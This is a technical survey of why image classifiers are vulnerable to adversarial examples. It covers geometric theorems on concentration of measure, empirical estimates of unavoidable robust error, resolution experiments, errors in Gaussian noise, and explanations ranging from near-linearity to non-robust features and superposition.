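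The part of the cube outside the class has at least half the volume, so a is at least zero. The volume farther than ε from that part is therefore at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) × ε), which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Multiplying this bound by U, the highest density, gives an upper limit on the probability that an image is safe.

Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so U = 2. For ε = 1, the formula gives 98.6%. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, two random points are about 23 apart, while a change of length 1, spread evenly, moves each value by only about 0.018, or fewer than five brightness steps. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, so a change of length 1 is still enough for larger images, where it is fainter because it is spread over more pixels.

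The result depends heavily on U, the limit on density. If every pixel value in a class stays between 0 and 0.5, the class fills at most 1/2ⁿ of the cube, so U is at least 2ⁿ. For n = 3,072, the formula guarantees nothing until ε is about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

The guarantee is also much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. For example, if a classifier's output depends only on whether one pixel's value is above 0.5, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change the output only when that value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of points in the cube. Shafahi and colleagues found that cases like this come close to their bound, so a better proof would not strengthen the guarantee much.

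A classifier can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" over most of the cube. The attacker can then push images into the "don't know" region, so the classifier still fails to label them.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a function *g*, called a generator, turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image. Many image-generating networks start from random numbers in this way. The paper makes no direct assumption about the density of images. The generator must be smooth, meaning that changing its input by a distance r changes the image by at most L × r for some constant L. The full theorem allows a more general kind of smoothness.

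If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, then for at least

1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²))

of them, a change of size η or less is enough to change the label. For η = 2L this is 83%. The proof applies the same inequality for normal distributions to the generator's inputs. Most inputs are close to one that leads to a different label, and smoothness keeps the two images close as well. The altered image is also one that the generator can produce, so it is still on the data manifold.

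Whether 2L is small relative to the length of an image depends on d, the number of inputs to the generator, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues scaled the images so that their average length matched that of the generator's input, about √d. If L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of the length of a typical image for d = 100, and 2% for d = 10,000.

An attacker who may leave the generator's range can sometimes succeed with a smaller change. A defender can limit this advantage by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifying that image instead. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the smallest successful change is then at least half as large as the smallest one within the generator's range.

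They also proved a version of this result for two classifiers. Suppose the two disagree on a share q of generated images, and each gives any one label to at most 0.5 − q of them. Then, for at least the share of images guaranteed above minus 2q, a single change of size η alters both classifiers' answers. This is one reason accurate models might share adversarial examples.

### What each theorem assumes

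| Theorem | Inputs | Condition on the classifier | What counts as success | Change that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Uniform on a sphere | Error rate μ(E) above zero | Wrong label for the altered input | About Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n on average |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above α(b₁) | Wrong label for the altered input | b₁ + b₂ for a share 1 − α(b₂) |
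| Shafahi and colleagues | In a cube, with density at most U | At most half of the volume goes to the class | Label differs from the original true label | Any ε for which U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε) is small |
| Fawzi and colleagues | From a smooth generator | No label covers more than half of the images | Label differs from the one before the change | 2L for at least 83% of images |

The two theorems about error sets do not constrain a perfect classifier. As μ(E) approaches zero, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) and the formula's upper bound on the distance both grow without limit. The length rule is one perfect classifier for the spheres, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.15 in any number of dimensions.

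Gilmer and colleagues proved that a classifier with a small but non-zero error rate must have errors close to typical points. Later papers sometimes miss the condition that the error rate is non-zero. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for example, write that, on the concentric spheres, "adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier", although they correctly note elsewhere that theorems about error sets require some errors. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain why training so often leaves some errors.

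The theorems for the cube and the generator cover perfect classifiers, because they use the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions. In the example where two classes each fill half of the cube, a change of length 1 moves most images across the true class boundary, so for a perfect classifier the theorem only describes how close the two classes are.

People also assign labels to images, so the generator theorem applies to them as well as to networks. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human judgements withstand small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

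## Whether the geometric theorems apply to real images

The theorems in the last section depend on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, and nobody can check those assumptions directly for photographs. Researchers have instead tested what the theorems imply for finite collections of images.

### A distant error set for handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues tried this on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. On a sphere, every cap with 1% of the area is equally far from the average point. But MNIST digits vary a lot along about 100 directions and very little along the rest, so the distance depends on where the errors are. If data are normally distributed with standard deviation σ in some direction, a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction that cuts off 1% of the data is about 2.33σ from the average point, so errors can be farther away in directions where the data vary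 more.

Gilmer and colleagues found the direction in which the digits vary most and placed a flat boundary across it, with 1% of the training images on the far side. They treated this far side, a half-space, as the error set. It also contained 1% of the test images, and the average ℓ2 distance from a test image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. For the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, which had an error rate of 1.4%, it was about 5.0, though a better attack might find closer errors.

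A boundary across a direction with little variation cut off only 0.01% of the images, yet the average distance to it was 0.084. This error set was a hundred times smaller than the first and nearly 80 times closer.

No theorem can therefore guarantee that every error set containing 1% of MNIST is closer than 6.59 on average. The ordinary network's errors were much closer than its error rate required. However, nobody has trained a network that makes its errors in this hypothetical half-space.

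### Estimating how much vulnerability is unavoidable

An average distance doesn't show how many images an attacker can get misclassified by moving each one at most a distance ε. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the smallest possible number for a given error rate α. Among all sets that contain at least a share α of the images, they looked for the one with the fewest images within ε of it. The images that a classifier with error rate α gets wrong form one of these sets, so no such classifier can have fewer images within ε of its errors.

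Nobody can search all possible sets, so the researchers used simple ones. For ℓ∞ budgets, they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and treated everything outside the boxes as an error. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of boxes and the number of images increase together at suitable rates. With a limited dataset, the boxes can overfit. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, the error set was within 8/255 of 13.7% of the training images but 18.1% of the test images.

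A classifier that erred only on this set would misclassify 5.9% of the test images, rising to 18.1% under attack. The network trained by Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7%, rising to 53% under attack. To compare the two at closer error rates, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a larger error set that contained 14.2% of the images, and 29.2% were either in it or close enough for an attack to move them into it.

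Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, got much lower estimates with half-spaces than with boxes. For example, a classifier might err only on the half-space containing the brightest 5% of photographs. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 8/255 can raise the average brightness by at most 0.031, so only photographs that are already nearly bright enough are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues searched for directions in which the images vary a lot compared with how far an ℓ∞ attacker can move them.

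The table gives the share of test images that are in the best error set found or within reach of it. The sets themselves contain about 1% of the images for MNIST and 5–6% for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
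| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

They also checked the method on normally distributed data, for which the true answer is 84.13%. It gave 84.18%, while the box method gave nothing below 100%.

For a classifier with a 5% error rate on CIFAR-10, the unavoidable error rate under attack at 8/255 is therefore at most about 6.3%. It may be lower, since a better search could find a better set. In the earlier work, Mahloujifar and colleagues judged the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues to be close to the limit, because its error rate under attack was 10.7% and they estimated the limit at 8.3%. The half-space estimate is 1.8% at almost the same ordinary error rate, which overturns that conclusion.

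Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't prove that anyone can train a classifier that reaches 6.3%. Their hypothetical classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the half-space, and they acknowledge that it may not be learnable.

### When a robust classifier can exist

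The theorem for the cube guarantees little when a class is concentrated in a tiny part of the cube. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if there is some concentration of this kind.

A distribution in n dimensions is localised if some set contains at least 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most C × exp(−nε), for some constant C. Pal and colleagues call this "concentrated", but it differs from concentration of measure, which is about distances to large sets. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and a classifier errs on at most a fraction δ of them when each input can be changed by up to ε in ℓ2 distance. Then at least one class must be localised, with C equal to the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, all of them must be localised, with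 Kδ in place of δ.

In the proof, a safe input has to be more than ε from the edge of the region with its label. Removing a layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume, which is less than exp(−nε). For example, removing the outer 1% of a ball's radius in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. Nearly all of the class has to fit into the remaining volume.

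Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, with at most a share γ of each class lying within 2ε of the sets that contain the other classes. Under both conditions, some classifier errs on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attack. It gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, and the 2ε gap keeps these enlarged sets from overlapping.

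In one of their examples, the first class occupies a small cap on a sphere, with points denser towards the centre so that their distances from it are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If the decision boundary follows the edge of the cap, a change of 0.01 along the surface can fool the classifier on 10% of the first class. In 500 dimensions, the same change affects almost none of the second class, because nearly all of it is about 1.5 from the boundary. The first class has infinite density at the centre of the cap, so a theorem that requires bounded density gives no guarantee here.

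People recognise photographs despite small changes, so Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are probably localised. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to train a robust classifier in general, and finding one may still be computationally hard.

Localisation also doesn't prevent the theorems about error sets from applying. The concentric spheres have zero volume in 500-dimensional space and are 0.3 apart, so they meet both of Pal and colleagues' conditions for any ε below 0.15. A robust classifier must therefore exist, and the length rule is one. But if a classifier has a 1% error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Whether the same is true of real images depends on how probability is distributed within each class. Prescott and colleagues' estimates help to measure that distribution, but the volume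 of the class does not.

### The same images at four resolutions

Researchers often compare small MNIST digits with large ImageNet photographs, but these differ in content as well as size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separated the two by shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30: 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
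- ResynthDB: 17,411 images from ten image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

For each dataset and resolution, they trained four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model. Each architecture came in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG-compressed inputs and with denoised inputs. This made 192 networks in total.

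They first estimated how localised the classes were. For each class, they aligned a box with the directions in which the images vary most and made it just large enough to contain every image. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The typical side of the box, measured by the geometric mean, is exp(−λ). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Over the same range of image sizes, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. The increase is plausible because neighbouring pixels are more alike in larger images, which leaves many directions in which the images hardly vary.

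The exact values are less reliable. A class with fewer images than dimensions gives a box with zero volume, and a 96×96 colour image has 27,648 dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore used smaller images for this test and made at least 30,000 altered versions per class by rotating, cropping, compressing and otherwise changing the images. VegSeed has only 300 original images per class. Even with independent, normally distributed data, having barely more images than dimensions makes the box too thin. By a rough calculation, this would raise λ for VegSeed by about 0.4, out of a total increase of 2.1.

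The guarantee for the cube fails by a much wider margin than that. The average density in the box is 1 divided by its volume, or exp(λn), so the highest density U must be at least this large. Substituting this into the formula from the last section gives, at best,

1 − exp(λn − πε²) / (2πε).

For the result to be positive, the mean squared change per pixel value, ε²/n, must exceed roughly λ/π, which is about 0.25 when λ = 0.80. An attacker allowed that much change could replace any image with a uniform grey. At 96×96 pixels the threshold is about 0.93, close to the maximum possible change of 1. Successful attacks in the experiments typically needed a mean squared change between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

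The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for these images, but that doesn't mean a robust classifier exists for them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues didn't test whether the classes were far enough apart, a test they consider generally intractable for real images.

### Why the effect of resolution depends on the measure

To measure robustness, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran PGD with a perturbation budget large enough not to constrain the attack, and stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. They tuned the attack to keep changes to the images small, then recorded the mean squared error per pixel value that was enough to cause misclassification of 90% of the images the network had originally classified correctly.

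For all 32 combinations of dataset, architecture and defence tested on Food-30 and ResynthDB, constructing an adversarial example took less squared error at 400 pixels a side than at 64. For the most robust network at each resolution, the required error fell about sixfold on Food-30 and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions increases.

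However, mean squared error is the squared ℓ2 length of the change divided by the number of pixel values. An image with 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many values as one with 64, so a change of the same ℓ2 length would have a mean squared error 39 times smaller. The table gives some of the results as ℓ2 lengths, calculated by multiplying the mean squared error by the number of values and taking the square root.

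| Dataset and network | Squared error (millionths), 64 px | Squared error (millionths), 400 px | ℓ2 length, 64 px | ℓ2 length, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust | 667 | 43.2 | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, most robust | 316 | 56.8 | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 71.1 | 3.08 | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| VegSeed, undefended CLIP | 1.74 | 0.173 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| ResynthDB, undefended ResNet-50 | 6.93 | 0.053 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

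For the undefended CLIP model on VegSeed, the squared error of the attacker's change fell tenfold at the higher resolution, but its total length roughly doubled. The attacker needs a fainter change, yet the decision boundary is farther away in the space of images. The most robust networks follow the same pattern. On ResynthDB, the undefended ResNet-50 and MobileNet became easier to fool by both measures, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole effect.

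The CLIP result is also complicated by the fact that CLIP resizes every input to 224×224 pixels, so the pretrained network always receives the same number of values and only the number that the attacker can change varies. At 400 pixels a side, the typical change was about a tenth of one brightness step, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would probably remove much of it.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues helps to choose between the measures. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, b pixels wide. They proved that if every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε, every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length b × ε, and vice versa. The limit on robustness therefore stays the same in mean squared error but grows b-fold in ℓ2 length. Enlarging images from 64 to 400 pixels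 a side this way would multiply the ℓ2 limit by 6.25. On VegSeed, the length of the changes that fooled the undefended CLIP model grew only about twofold, so the model lost robustness relative to this standard.

The theorem concerns the best possible classifier. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. With adversarial training, the length of the perturbation needed to fool the networks roughly doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit on robustness. The extra pixels, which added no new content, therefore made ordinarily trained networks less robust but did not make robustness harder to achieve in principle.

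Image content also affects how easily classifiers are fooled, even when the images are about the same size. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, with MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely.

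Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks. They proved that if a classifier gives every class at least a share V₀ of the cube, the ℓ2 length needed to reach a chosen class exceeds that of an untargeted attack by at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). For V₀ = 0.1, this is 0.86 in any number of dimensions. The proof depends on density in the same way as the original theorem, so it gives no useful guarantee for these images either.

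In their experiments, targeted attacks against the most robust networks needed 3.5 to 3.8 times as much squared error as untargeted ones at 64 pixels a side, averaged over the target classes. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.3 on VegSeed and 2.6 on Food-30, but was 3.9 on ResynthDB. For the hardest target class on ResynthDB, it was about 6.5 at both resolutions. The extra squared error needed to target a chosen class was therefore moderate, but it didn't always shrink as resolution increased.

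### Errors in random noise

A researcher who doesn't know the distribution of photographs can still choose the distribution of noise added to one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, assuming that the noise left the correct label unchanged. If the decision boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy copies are misclassified, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is exactly

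*d* = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance *d* from an image to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.54 away from the original, or about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues tested this formula on networks with curved boundaries. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that caused 1% errors and used PGD to find the distance *d* to the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were close to the predicted line, *d* = 2.33σ. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Given how often these networks fail in noise, a flat boundary would therefore produce adversarial examples at roughly the distances observed.

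The formula can still be badly wrong for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, from which the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to that class. A targeted attack reached the class at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different error only 0.024 away. Assuming a flat boundary also underestimated the errors in Sutton and colleagues' tests, but their noise was at most ten times as long as the attack perturbation. The CIFAR-10 noise that causes a 1% error rate is about 24 times as long, so a flat boundary may be a better model for common errors than for rare ones.

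A theorem about the noisy copies holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the copies are errors, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ). The argument is the same as for the sphere, except that a half-space is the error set that maximizes this distance. It needs no assumption about natural images because the noise is normal by construction. Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy for 200 steps. In all five networks, the distances were already close to the maximum. To become much more robust around its noisy images, each network would have had to make fewer errors on them.

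This guarantee applies only to the noisy copies, which can be visibly grainy. For the clean image, the relationship has been observed but not proved, and it has at least one clear exception. In noise with σ = 0.3, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks had 78.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the way the trained network processes pixels, apparently by applying a threshold that removes small changes, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

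On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the relationship between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error held better when Ford and colleagues changed the training. Training on noisy images moved the nearest errors farther away, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also reduced errors in noise. Several published defences that only hid the gradients from attackers did not improve accuracy in noise.

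However, eliminating errors on noisy images is difficult. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of new noisy images. People also handle noisy photographs better than these networks did, so the distance formula does not explain why the networks make so many errors on them.

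## What the trained network contributes to its own fragility

High-dimensional geometry makes some errors on attacked photographs unavoidable, but trained networks make far more. The additional errors must come from what the networks learn. Different researchers have blamed networks' near-linear response to their inputs, the angle of the decision boundary, behaviour on inputs unlike any real image, the patterns networks learn from data, and how they store those patterns.

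### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks, because the worst-case shift in a linear classifier's score grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score itself can grow just as fast. If an image gets larger while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same.

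To test the effect of image size, researchers trained two linear SVMs to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, one on images 28 pixels a side and the other on the same images enlarged to 200. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The ℓ2 change needed to fool them on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to image width, so the change was equally visible at both sizes.

They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on this task learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right equally. An attacker who follows its gradient has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also be unsure of the class of that grey image.

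The effect of dimension depends on how the weights line up with the images. Training can align the weights with the difference between the classes, so that the pixels' contributions to the score add up. With random weights, most contributions cancel, and the score grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, which leaves it tiny compared with the worst-case shift.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that deep networks with random weights are vulnerable to adversarial examples. For a random linear function of d inputs, the typical distance from an input x to the nearest point where the score changes sign is about ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 1.8% of the length. The same holds for a nonlinear function if its gradient hardly changes over that distance.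 The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but they showed that in wide networks of fixed depth these jumps have little combined effect near x.

Their theorem concerns a network with a single output. For any fixed non-zero input, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random weights, some step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output and leaves it at least as large as before. The length of this step is at most

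c × ‖x‖ × √(ln(1/δ)/d),

where c depends only on the depth. The constant c grows exponentially with depth, and some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no nearby sign change to find.

The theorem applies to networks very unlike practical ones. For a network with ℓ hidden layers and a widest layer of D units, the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ ln D)^(240ℓ) units, where C is an unspecified constant. Unless C is tiny, nobody could build such a network. The theorem also treats any change of output as a successful attack, because an untrained network has not learned correct answers that an attack could change. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

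Evidence from trained networks is mixed on whether near-linearity explains their fragility. The fast gradient sign method relies on near-linearity and often works, but attacks that recompute the gradient at each step work better, so the gradient must change within the perturbation budget. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers that are less linear have not proved more robust.

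### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a different cause, a class boundary tilted so that it lies close to the data. Suppose the data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, like points scattered on a thin sheet, and a boundary that cuts straight through the sheet separates the two classes. Tilting that boundary until it lies almost flat against the sheet changes few classifications, because the sheet is so thin, but it brings the boundary close to nearly every point.

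One calculation uses normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. When the boundary's weight vector turns from 9 to 81 degrees towards the thin direction, only 0.2% of the classifier's answers change, but the distance from a typical point to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its starting value. At 89 degrees, 1.8% of the answers have changed and the distance is 1/57 of its starting value.

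Training can tilt a classifier's decision boundary, as an experiment with SVMs trained to tell images of 3s from 7s showed. The SVMs were trained with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that limits how closely a model fits its training data. The angle between an SVM's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation than that, the SVMs fitted the training set almost perfectly but made more errors on the test set, and their weights shifted to directions in which digits vary little. The perturbations that fooled them changed from visible smudges to faint noise, like the perturbations that fool deep networks.

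Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks are fragile because overfitting tilts their decision boundaries. Their own results make this doubtful, since they show that a severely tilted boundary can still classify new digits very well. When they rescaled the pixels to have equal variance before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the boundary's tilt angle rose to more than 85 degrees. Another kind of rescaling produced a classifier that had a 1.5% error rate but could be fooled by changes of about 10⁻¹⁸.

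Tilting towards directions in which the data varies little may be common in image classifiers, but it can't be the only cause of nearby errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on concentric spheres without ever showing it the same point twice, so it had no fixed sample to overfit. The points on a sphere also vary equally in every direction along it, yet the attack still found errors on the inner sphere. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

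### Errors off the data manifold

Training constrains a network's outputs on the data manifold but only very weakly elsewhere. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples lie outside the manifold. To test this on a known manifold, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, constructed one from images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, stretched, slanted and rotated.

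For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image they could produce by transforming the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They got a similar result for handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks. The transformations have six parameters and an image has 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold and would also leave the manifold nearly at right angles. The measurement shows that attacks leave the manifold, but not that errors are unusually common outside it.

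Stutz and colleagues also found errors on the manifold. They did this by changing the transformation parameters of the letters or, for handwriting and clothing, the inputs of an image generator trained on one class, rather than by changing pixels directly. These attacks made recognisable changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Adversarial examples of this kind were harder to find than ordinary ones. The generators only approximate the real manifold, so some of the images may lie slightly off it.

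When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in networks with adversarial training. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for, and that robustness to ordinary attacks is largely a separate matter. The hypothesis is therefore right that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but wrong if it is taken to mean that networks are reliable on the manifold.

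### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because some easily disrupted patterns help them classify images. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and *f* shifted to have mean zero, the feature is useful if the average of y × *f*(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging change to each image within the perturbation budget. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will also learn features that an attacker can reverse.

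Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original training set.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Use projected gradient descent to make a small change that leads the network to put the image in the target class. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the altered images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

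In one version the target classes were random, and in the other each class had a fixed target, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". To a person, the second training set looks entirely mislabelled. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
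| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more striking, even though the accuracies are lower. A network that learned what people see in those images would label every real dog a frog and score 0%. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also identifies real dogs.

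Reliance on fragile features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data find similar fragile features, so a change that reverses a feature in one network often reverses it in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally.

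In 2019, the journal *Distill* published several replies to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In one, Preetum Nakkiran argued that adversarial examples are "just bugs, too". He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that fragile features are enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that they are the only cause.

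Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations might also contain a little robust information about the target class. He found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random-target version, but it can't explain the fixed-target result, because the robust features in that version mostly point to the wrong class. Goh also noted that a feature could meet the formal definition by mixing a robust, useful signal with fragile noise. Ilyas and colleagues replied that a network trained on such features would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

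Whether these features count as a defect depends partly on what the classifier is for. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, treats them as real predictive tools that people can't use, perhaps because our eyesight isn't sharp enough. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, the labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images tested, so some of these images may not be as meaningless to people as they seem.

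### Features that share directions

A network often has to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 numbers. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. Researchers call this superposition. The interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features whose interference adds up.

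Suppose a network stores the evidence for four classes in two dimensions, with class 1 opposite class 3 and class 2 opposite class 4. Its score for class 1 is the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3. Take an input with evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.4 for class 2 and none for the others. The network correctly classifies the input as class 1. If an attacker adds 0.15 of evidence for class 3, the score for class 1 drops to 0.35 and the network switches to class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. With four dimensions, the network could keep the evidence for each class separate, and this attack would fail.

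Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger versions of this task. They trained linear networks to squeeze the evidence for up to 90 classes through a narrow layer. Because they could recompute the true label after every change, they counted only attacks that changed the output and left the correct answer the same. To move an input from class j to class k, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

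**w**ᵢ · (**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ),

where **w**ᵢ is the direction the network uses for class i. If all the directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except j and k.

The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is expected because the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two scores in a linear network. The transfer result is more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers with an added narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

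Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed in more features per dimension and became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

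Nobody can count the features in a real image classifier directly, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than in ordinary ones, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD activated 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

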